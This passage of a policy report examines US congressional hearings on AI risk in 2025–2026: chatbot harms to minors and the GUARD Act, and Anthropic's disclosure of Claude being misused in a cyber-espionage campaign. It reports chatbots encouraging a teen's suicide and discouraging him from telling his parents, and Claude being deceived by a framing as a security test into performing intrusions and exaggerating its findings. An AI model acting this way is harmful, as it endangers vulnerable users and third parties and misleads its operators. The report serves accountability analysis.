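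The hearing revealed few new facts. Anthropic had already published the tests that alarmed members. The material most likely to be new was Clark's written comparison of Claude with an updated DeepSeek model, then weeks old. The DeepSeek model refused 4 of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. The Claude models did better, but they still answered about half of the questions. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that American models "consistently refuse" such requests. He repeated the figures in his reply but did not correct her.

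No company made a commitment specific enough for anyone to check whether it was kept. Clark offered further conversations and supported more data sharing, but he didn't promise a particular test or a date.

The testimony did not prompt the bills that members promoted that day. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were already introducing the No Adversarial AI Act, which, according to Executive Gov, would bar federal agencies from using AI linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Krishnamoorthi had announced the AGI Safety Act before any witness spoke.

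Moran's later work is better evidence of the hearing's influence. Exactly a year after the hearing, he introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, refers to systems that speed up their own development, the subject of his question to Clark and Beall. But he already understood the subject when he asked, so he might have written the bill without the hearing.

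According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Moran joined Lieu in July 2026 in proposing a bill to require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and Beall's AI Policy Network backed it. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is a more obvious explanation for its timing than a hearing 13 months earlier.

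The votes that followed were mostly about China. Beall had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict cloud access to American chips. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, and the Office of Rep. Lawler gives the vote as 369 to 22. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Both ideas were older than the hearing. The select committee can't approve bills, so its members had to persuade other committees to act.

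The main exception is a provision on AGI in the defense law of December 2025. Kraus (2026) explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the provision created a Pentagon committee to forecast progress, study adversaries' work and plan for the risks of systems such as AGI. The same law restricted the use of DeepSeek in the military and intelligence agencies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped shape both chambers' versions of the AGI provision. If that is right, lobbying explains the provision more directly than the hearing does.

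A few members kept paying attention to loss of control, but interest did not spread steadily. The subject received little attention, if any, in the March and June 2026 hearings, and strong interest returned only after the Hugging Face incident. The next month, a Democrat and a Republican proposed monitoring how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, the capability that had concerned Moran in 2025. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, cited the incident as a reason to act. The dispute over whether America could risk slowing down while China raced ahead resumed that September at Hawley's hearing on rogue agents.

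## Hearing from injured families: the 2025 inquiries into chatbots and minors

The witnesses who warned Congress about loss of control in June 2025 relied mainly on laboratory tests and predictions. In September, three parents told a Senate subcommittee about their sons' conversations with chatbots. Two of the sons had died. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors from using companion chatbots.

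### Meta's rules and Hawley's investigation

The inquiry began after Reuters reported on August 14, 2025 on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

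Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages contradicted company policy and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots did the things it permitted.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, opened an investigation the next day. He asked mostly for records, whereas many of the questions senators sent to OpenAI in 2024 had been about policy. His letter, in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) from his office, demanded every draft of the rules by September 19, along with safety reviews, incident logs, and documents showing who had changed the rules and when.

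Even a letter from a committee chair may not get a full answer. In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained to Zuckerberg that Meta had still not fully answered their oversight requests, which by then also covered matters other than chatbots.

### What the parents told the subcommittee

The hearing on September 16, 2025, lasted an hour and 42 minutes, and seven senators attended. Hawley had invited Zuckerberg and representatives of other companies, but none came. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records that all five witnesses testified under oath.

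Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, described the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months in romantic and sexual role play on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person.

A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, told her story publicly for the first time. Her son, who has autism, began to harm himself after using the same app and was living in a residential treatment facility when she testified. Hawley displayed messages in which a chatbot blamed the boy's parents for his distress and discouraged him from showing them his injuries.

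Matthew Raine's son Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died in April 2025 at age 16. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and had offered to write a suicide note. When Adam wanted to leave a sign that his family would notice, ChatGPT urged him not to.

All three families had sued. The messages are their firmest evidence, because both sides in a lawsuit can check them against the company's logs. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused a death, and no jury had decided that question when the parents testified. OpenAI later argued in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he used it. Klobuchar raised some of those referrals at the hearing. The referrals are consistent with Raine's account, since he complained that ChatGPT continued the conversation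 when Adam ignored them. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury will probably never test her allegations.

Doe said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100, a widely reported claim that was less clear than it sounded. When Hawley asked whether the company had "offered" her $100, she said yes, although a liability cap is different from an offer. *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the company denied making such an offer or claiming such a limit in her case, while a lawyer for the family pointed to the app's terms of service.

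### What the experts added

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for children, presented evidence from chatbot tests, independent of any one family's experience. His group and Stanford Medicine ran the tests through accounts set up as 14-year-old users. Even when testers referred plainly to suicide, Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. Torney said that only Meta's crisis communications team had responded to the findings. Other researchers can repeat such tests after a company changes its product, which makes them especially useful for writing safety standards.

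Torney's best-known statistic was weaker. He told the senators that three in four teenagers were already using AI companions, but his group's survey, as Senator Markey's office cites it, found that 72% had used one at least once. Two days after the hearing, Hawley wrote that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots", which changed teenagers to children, companions to chatbots, and having tried one to current use.

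Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, argued that teenagers need practice at handling disagreement, which they can't get from a chatbot designed to agree with them. He called the shift from human friends to chatbots "a crisis for our species". But when Britt asked about long-term effects, he said researchers still needed to study them because the technology was so new.

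### What the companies changed

Meta and OpenAI both announced changes before anyone testified. By late August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* (2025). Meta was under pressure from the Reuters report and a letter from 44 state attorneys general, as well as from Hawley's letter. On August 26, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It promised parental controls a week later.

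On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a plan to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently. Hawley held up a copy and said it had come out "just coincidentally" that day. OpenAI released its parental controls on September 29.

Character.AI made the biggest change. On October 29, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. This largely gave Garcia and Torney what they had asked for, though only on one app. The company had probably made the decision before the bill was introduced, and it was also facing lawsuits and a federal inquiry, but the hearing and the expected bill likely added to the pressure.

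Raine wanted OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or immediately withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Five months later, in February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that few people still chose it.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the House hearing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had begun its own inquiry on September 11, five days before the parents testified. It ordered seven companies to explain how they built, tested, made money from and safeguarded their chatbots. Six were Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI (Tech Policy Press, 2025), and the seventh was Instagram, which Meta owns.

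On September 18, Hawley extended his investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, and gave them until October 17 to produce documents. In his letter, which his office published in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he wrote that the parents' testimony had widened the investigation's scope. The FTC had already sent compulsory orders to all five companies or their owners, so the hearing added little to the government's ability to obtain records.

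The congressional inquiry added sworn public testimony and a quicker route to a bill. FTC studies can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and did not publish its findings until September 2024. Congress could also ban companion chatbots for minors, which the FTC could not do through a study.

The House took up the subject on November 18, when the Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee heard two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher, but no parents. The subcommittee had announced that it would examine chatbots' benefits as well as their risks. *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D* (Wei, 2025) drew on a practice that treats adults, which broadened the subject from children to mental health in general. Specialists usually offer more analysis than parents do, but Hawley cited Sewell Setzer's death when he argued for his bill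 the following April, according to K-12 Dive.

### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the hearing, with Blumenthal, Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. The bill eventually had 20 sponsors (13 Democrats and seven Republicans). They included every senator who attended the hearing except Klobuchar.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints both the original text and the version the Judiciary Committee approved, so readers can compare each with what the witnesses requested.

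| Request at the hearing | Original bill | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| No AI companions for minors (Torney, Garcia) | Yes | Yes, with a new definition |
| Age checks (Torney, Garcia) | For all chatbots | For AI companions only |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human (Prinstein) | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
| No posing as a therapist (Prinstein) | Yes | Yes |
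| No discussion of suicide or self-harm with minors (Raine) | A crime to offer a chatbot that encourages either, to users of any age; fine up to $100,000 | A crime only if it solicits, induces or coerces minors; fine up to $250,000 |
| Safety tests before release (Doe, Garcia) | No | No |
| Families' access to the courts (Doe) | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |
| Privacy for children's data (Prinstein) | Only for age-check data | Only for age-check data |

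To convict a company under the bill, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue a company that failed to check ages or let minors use AI companions.

The new definition of a companion matters most for cases like Adam Raine's. The original bill covered chatbots "designed" to encourage friendship or emotional interaction, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover ChatGPT, a general assistant. The committee's version defines a companion by its behaviour, covering a chatbot that simulates a continuing relationship or emotional interaction and, for example, expresses lasting affection for the user. ChatGPT had assured Adam that it was "still your friend", so a prosecutor could argue that it qualified.

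The hearing probably influenced the GUARD Act. Hawley told the witnesses that Congress should start by letting victims sue, but the bill instead contained measures that Torney and Prinstein had recommended. Hawley and Durbin put a right to sue in a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act. The ideas in the GUARD Act predated the hearing, however. Common Sense Media had called for keeping minors off companion apps in April 2025, and California's legislature had passed a bill on companion chatbots a few days before the hearing.

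The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Bereaved parents watched the vote, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Koch (2026) reported in *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed* that Hawley demanded an immediate floor vote from Majority Leader Thune and threatened to force one if necessary. The bill went on the Senate calendar on May 11 but apparently had not received a floor vote by early December. Like Grassley's whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

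Competing bills made a floor vote harder to arrange. Cruz and Schatz proposed a bill that would set limits only for children under 13, require no age verification, and give parents access to their children's chats (Mitchell, 2026, *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*). John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced another chatbot bill in June. The same month, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a broader package on children's online safety, which lacked the legal duty to prevent harm that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate Commerce Committee responded in August with four proposals, some of which covered chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

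### Privacy, age checks and speech

Senators Padilla and Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but had doubts about it. Padilla worried about the privacy and security of age verification. Cruz objected to a total ban on chatbots for children and praised a Texas school that teaches with AI. Cruz overstated the bill's reach, since it bans only companion chatbots for minors.

The privacy objection is that a company can't identify children without checking adults too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that these checks usually require biometric data or government identification, and could deter people from asking about politics or a medical problem anonymously. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the stored data would attract criminals.

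The committee's version partly addresses these objections. It requires age checks only for companion chatbots, lets companies rely on age information from a bank or app store, and forbids them to share the data or keep it longer than necessary. But security rules can't prevent every breach, and an adult who wants a companion would still have to prove their age to someone.

EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the bill gives parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal if a company mistakes an adult for a child. It also warned that the definition of a companion was so vague that cautious companies might shut teenagers out of homework help or customer service. The committee rewrote the definition but added no provision for consent or appeals. The behavioural test may strengthen EFF's warning, since a general chatbot could count as a companion if enough users confide in it.

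Objections based on free speech are harder to assess, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat such output as protected speech at that stage. Blumenthal told the parents that a chatbot is a product, like a car, and that its maker should be responsible for defects. Prinstein argued that lawmakers could regulate the features that keep children engaged without regulating content. That distinction suits a rule against posing as a human but works less well for the crimes the bill would create, which depend on what a chatbot writes. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in June 2025, but much of what companion chatbots write is lawful for minors to read, so the ruling may not protect the whole bill.

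Some critics preferred other methods. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommended parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warned of conflicting rules. The GUARD Act would not prevent such conflicts, because it lets states keep stricter laws.

At the committee vote, Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'" and predicted that companies would oppose the bill in private, whatever they said in public. McQue (2026) found something similar in the states in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*: technology companies were helping to draft safety rules while trying to exempt some of their main products.

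### Why harm moves Congress faster than forecasts

Durbin attributed the senators' unusual agreement to families who had told the committee about earlier tragedies online. He said "what was an issue far away came close to home". Psychologists have found that people often give more help to a named victim than to a group described only by statistics, although later studies suggest the effect is small.

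Saunders and Raine both wanted Congress to prevent future harm, but Raine's testimony was easier to check because it described something that had already happened. A senator who doubted him could ask to see the messages. Saunders's estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophe was harder to judge because there was no similar event to compare it with.

The lawsuits helped the subcommittee find families who had lawyers, records and a clear account of what had gone wrong. They also gave witnesses a financial interest in the outcome, and gave companies a good reason to stay away, since an executive's testimony could be used against the company in court. Testimony at a hearing based on pending cases is therefore likely to come mainly from the plaintiffs.

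Child safety was also familiar, and most senators had already voted for the Kids Online Safety Act. Doe compared safeguards to seat belts, Blumenthal talked about defective brakes, and Durbin recalled his fight against tobacco. Blackburn listed things the law already keeps from children, such as alcohol and strip clubs. Senators could borrow remedies from all of these, but they had no comparable precedent for an AI system that resists correction.

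These advantages do not show that chatbots are the greater danger. Waiting for identifiable victims keeps Congress from legislating against imaginary risks, but it is a poor rule when a disaster may be irreversible. Despite committee enthusiasm, the hearing had still not produced a federal law almost 15 months after the parents testified.

### Did the inquiry displace attention to loss of control?

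The argument for displacement is that committees have limited time, and that a member who supports age checks can claim to have acted on AI safety, even though age checks would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's systems. Politicians can also treat child safety separately from other AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. The parents who had a view on this had told Klobuchar that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI. The exemption met their most immediate concern but did not give state laws on frontier models the same protection.

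Blumenthal and Hawley's conduct suggests that concern about chatbots displaced little of the attention to catastrophic risk. Blumenthal told the parents that chatbot harm needed "action on its own as a separate issue" from his broader framework, and less than two weeks later he and Hawley introduced a bill to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. Attention to the two subjects also rose together in 2026. On one day in October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, and Cantwell published a plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

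Some ideas from the hearing may have carried over into a draft Senate AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, the principle Blumenthal had defended for children's products at the hearing. But the term is common in negligence law, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

The hearing did little to help members understand loss of control, even though the chatbot cases were relevant to it. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, so it was selling a system whose behavior it could not reliably control. Hawley told the witnesses that companies had caused the harm deliberately, for profit. Raine also thought OpenAI could fix the problem, because ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political topics. If they are right, lawsuits and fines should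 work well. If the companies don't know how to make safeguards work reliably, penalties may persuade them to withdraw a product from children, as Character.AI did, but will not by themselves make the underlying model controllable.

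## Following up a company's disclosure: the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, around the time the parents testified about chatbots, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its AI model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It published a report on November 13. Congress heard about the danger from the company whose product the hackers misused, rather than from a former employee, a leaked document or a lawsuit.

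### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The number of targets was easy to mistake for the number of victims, and CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* put the breaches at 30 or more.

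Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of each intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude hindered the operators by often exaggerating what it had found and sometimes claiming to have login details that did not work.

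The percentage seems to cover the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people had to do this. Klein thought that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. That is a large saving in labour, but probably only for a group skilled enough to build the framework.

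### Outside doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the attackers' IP addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. The computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that existing defences could detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in.

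Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. This meant some experts could test the evidence, but the public and most members of Congress had to rely on the company's account.

As evidence of Chinese responsibility, Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours and seemed to stop work on a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence that he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned the hackers' motive more than their identity. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen.

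Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the harshest critic. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too. His accusation is a reason to assess Anthropic's evidence separately from its policy advice, but it has no bearing on whether the campaign took place.

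### The letter to Dario Amodei

On November 26, Garbarino and two subcommittee chairs, Ogles and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, wrote to Amodei asking him to testify on December 17 and to confirm by December 3 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). They did not include a list of questions or request any documents.

The chairs said the campaign showed what a well-funded state group could now do with commercially available American AI products, "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". They also feared that hackers could use similar methods against large cloud services. A hearing might have tested whether Anthropic's safeguards had in fact been strong. Eleven of the letter's 12 footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a *Wall Street Journal* article about the campaign.

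Hawley had demanded internal records from Meta three months earlier. The different treatment of Anthropic is understandable, since Meta had been exposed by a leak and Anthropic had come forward itself. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* notes that the chairs praised the company for coming forward. Still, they approached the hearing with little information beyond what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

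Logan Graham appeared in Amodei's place, and neither Amodei nor the committee seems to have explained the change publicly. Google also sent a substitute, its security vice president Royal Hansen, for the head of its cloud business. Of the three chief executives invited, only Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange attended. The committee may not have minded, since no member complained about the absences at the hearing. Although the letter named Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee asked only for "representatives from each company" in a release from the same day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

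Graham's team tests models, so he was a good witness on what Claude could do and how quickly it was improving. Klein would have been a better witness on the evidence, because his team had investigated the campaign.

### The hearing of December 17, 2025

The official record is the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The hearing lasted just over two and a half hours, including a break for votes, and eight members asked questions. The campaign got only part of that time because the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Members also asked about immigration, electricity supplies and Nvidia's chip sales to China.

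Graham testified under oath and repeated the main figures from Anthropic's report. He stressed that the hackers had misused Claude but had not broken into Anthropic. In his written statement, he acknowledged the campaign's limits: Claude made things up, people still took the main decisions, and the hackers used no fundamentally new techniques. He also said that Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detect the campaign, which was not in the November report.

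Others made some claims that went beyond the evidence. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that China had launched an AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and Michael Coates, another witness, wrote that the targets were across the United States. In his statement, Graham described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Neither his statement nor Anthropic's report gives the number of American targets, and nobody asked him for it.

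Among the other witnesses, Hansen said that Google had found malicious software that uses an AI model while running to write new code or disguise itself. Coates, an investor who used to run security at Twitter, argued that AI was mainly reducing the time, cost and skill that familiar attacks require. He cited a Verizon study in which organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers could start exploiting well-known flaws on a large scale in a median of five days. Zervigon spoke mostly about the danger that quantum computers will break today's encryption, which had little to do with the campaign.

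### Detection and responsibility

Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks and how Anthropic would do it faster next time. Graham replied that the group had gone to great lengths to hide its location and activities, and had convinced Claude that the work was an ethical security test. Magaziner thought that any request to find vulnerabilities should trigger an immediate warning. This would be hard to implement because the people who defend a company's systems make the same request every day. Graham did not say how much sooner Anthropic could now catch such a campaign, or what the hackers had taken before it stopped them.

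Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether software or a person had discovered the attack. Graham said it was both, since an automated alert had prompted a human investigation. Luttrell wondered what would happen when attacks became too fast for people to investigate. Hansen answered that Google had been using earlier forms of AI to block attacks without human help for almost a decade.

Two Republicans asked about the government's role in the response. Brecheen wanted to know which division of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank its staff. Dale Strong of Alabama asked how much the department and CISA could see when someone misused an AI tool. Graham could not answer either question. Anthropic had said that it coordinated with the authorities, but the hearing did not establish which ones or how soon. No CISA official testified, though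 Bennie Thompson, the committee's ranking member, wrote that he hoped to question CISA officials soon.

Magaziner also asked whether the country needed baseline safety standards for AI products. Hansen described a voluntary framework that Google had developed, and Magaziner's time then expired.

No member asked whether Anthropic bore any responsibility for the break-ins. Members thanked the company even though its safeguards had failed, whereas senators had blamed OpenAI in September when ChatGPT's safeguards failed. There were good reasons to treat Anthropic differently, since professional spies had set out to deceive Claude. But the panel included none of the organisations that the hackers had attacked. A victim might have wanted something that Anthropic had no reason to suggest, such as a legal deadline for telling victims about an attack.

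Ogles ended the hearing by proposing a working group with the witnesses that would report to Congress. Axios later described the group as a possibility. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was the only member whose written questions appear in the record, and none was about the campaign. He asked Graham how AI safety measures could keep up with quantum computing. In reply, Graham repeated his requests for government testing, information sharing and chip controls.

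### The June 2026 hearing and the dispute over early access

When Ogles's subcommittee returned to the subject on June 4, 2026, nobody mentioned the 2025 campaign by name, and members were more concerned about Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Ogles said the order required classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. He listed the committee's work on AI so far but did not mention the working group.

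The hearing produced evidence that Anthropic's case was not isolated. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) reported that Google's threat intelligence group, which Joyce leads, had seen a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against Asian technology firms. Google had also found criminals who used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and it helped the maker fix the flaw before the criminals could exploit it widely. Google has an interest in the subject because it sells security products and has invested in Anthropic, but it was reporting its own observations of separate attacks.

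Magaziner used Mythos to argue for mandatory vetting. Anthropic had chosen to warn the government and let defenders use Mythos first. Large financial institutions had told Magaziner that the model found thousands of flaws they had not known about. He asked what would have happened if the company had released Mythos or sold it to the highest bidder. He welcomed the executive order but said that a voluntary system left the country "crossing our fingers". Ramirez, the subcommittee's ranking member, went further and wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release.

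Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser whose company secures AI-written code, was glad the order was voluntary. He thought the best protection was to give defenders wide access to the strongest models. He said models anyone can download were only a couple of months behind them, so attackers would soon have similar abilities anyway. This did not answer Magaziner's question about what would stop a company from selling a dangerous model.

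Cable's argument is stronger against long delays than short ones. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded safety group, estimated that foreign models trailed American ones by four to six months. Magaziner had in mind a vetting period of about 30 days, so defenders would still get a useful head start. Cable was more persuasive about how defenders use a head start. He said Anthropic had used Mythos to find and report about 1,500 flaws, and only 6% had fixes.

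Matthew Guariglia of the digital rights group EFF was more worried about the government. An agency with early access to a model could use it to find software flaws and keep them secret for its own spying. The National Security Agency had kept a flaw known as EternalBlue secret, and foreign governments and other hackers later exploited it. Guariglia also feared that the administration would give the best defensive tools to companies it favoured. Compulsory access would make both problems worse unless Congress restricted what agencies could do with the models.

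The other two witnesses took no side on whether vetting should be compulsory. Joyce said that AI was too important not to regulate well, and Meserole, whose group's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, praised CAISI's testing expertise. It was also unclear who would run the vetting. Magaziner understood that the order gave the main role to the Treasury, while a draft bill favoured the Commerce Department and a senior Republican had suggested CISA.

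The next day the House Homeland Security Committee's Republican majority published a summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). It quotes witnesses' answers to Ogles and Vince Fong, a California Republican, but leaves out the exchange about compulsory vetting.

The table compares what the witnesses recommended at the two hearings.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
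|---|---|---|
| Testing | Graham: a permanent legal basis and more resources for CAISI | Meserole: better ways of measuring models' abilities, with expert testers in government |
| Sharing information | Graham: formal channels between AI companies and the government. Hansen and Coates: renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat data | Meserole: clearer antitrust and export guidance, so that companies know what they may share |
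| Defence | Graham: models for defenders, and a government list of infrastructure to protect. Hansen: newer systems and AI that repairs flaws. Coates: automated defences | Joyce: grants for local services such as water and power. Cable: security rules for AI coding tools in government, and billions of dollars to repair open-source software |
| Standards | Graham: publication of safety tests by the largest developers. Hansen: industry security standards. Coates: secure design, consistent rules and disclosure of the AI models inside software | Guariglia: narrow rules on transparency and accountability |
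| China | Graham: strict controls on advanced chips | Meserole: action against distillation, here meaning the unauthorised training of a model on a rival's outputs. Cable: federal support for American open models |
| Encryption | Zervigon and Coates: a faster move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Zervigon also wanted federal money for it | None |
| Surveillance | None | Guariglia: a warrant before agents search Americans' communications, and limits on buying personal data |

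### When the company is the main witness

Anthropic supplied nearly all the facts about the campaign. At the hearing it was also a victim of the hackers' deception, an expert on the threat and a company with an interest in the remedy. On the House's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, which is meant to reveal some conflicts of this kind, Graham stated that Anthropic had received no federal grants or contracts related to the subject, and that CAISI tested its models under an unpaid voluntary agreement. The form covers government money but not how a company would benefit from the policies it recommends.

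Anthropic had much to gain from Graham's proposals. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and it was already supplying models to many of the largest cybersecurity companies. A stronger CAISI would extend a kind of testing Anthropic had already accepted. Anthropic did support disclosure rules that would bind large developers, including itself, but none of Graham's proposals would have required a company to detect misuse within a set time.

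The proposals may still be right. Coates, who did not represent an AI developer, shared Graham's concern about chip sales and also wanted more information sharing. Graham made a serious argument for the chip controls, writing that the hackers had to use an American model because China's were weaker, which gave Anthropic the chance to catch them. That is hard to reconcile with Saade's view that Chinese state hackers could have built their own tools. If she is right, the chip controls contributed less to the detection than Graham claimed. A committee could have asked intelligence officials whose account was more accurate.

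Treating Anthropic harshly would also have carried a risk. No federal law specifically required an AI developer to publish a report like this one, so other companies might have decided not to disclose attacks. But a committee can check a company's facts without blaming the company. Anthropic continued to disclose such cases and published another report on misuse in September 2026.

The committee could start with the timeline. Anthropic's records should show when the hackers opened their accounts, when the first automated alert appeared, when someone read it and when the company told each victim. Committee staff could examine these records in private to avoid helping other hackers. They could also ask the agencies that Anthropic contacted what they received and when, and whether they agreed that China was responsible.

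The organisations that the hackers attacked have their own logs, so confidential interviews with a few of them would show whether the break-ins happened as Anthropic described. The other AI companies that received the indicators could say whether they found the same group on their systems. Separately, an outside analyst could recalculate the 80% to 90% figure from a sample of the logs, then repeat the calculation including the time people spent building the framework.

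### What the two hearings produced

The hearing produced little new information. The most useful new fact was the two-week delay, which Anthropic reported and nobody outside the company had confirmed. It was also informative that Graham could not say what CISA could see, because this pointed to a gap the committee had the authority to investigate. Google had published its discovery about the zero-day before Joyce testified.

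No company made a commitment at either hearing that anyone could later check. Graham said Anthropic would work hard to give defenders an advantage and offered to follow up with Brecheen about the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic had announced its detection improvements in November, before the committee wrote to Amodei.

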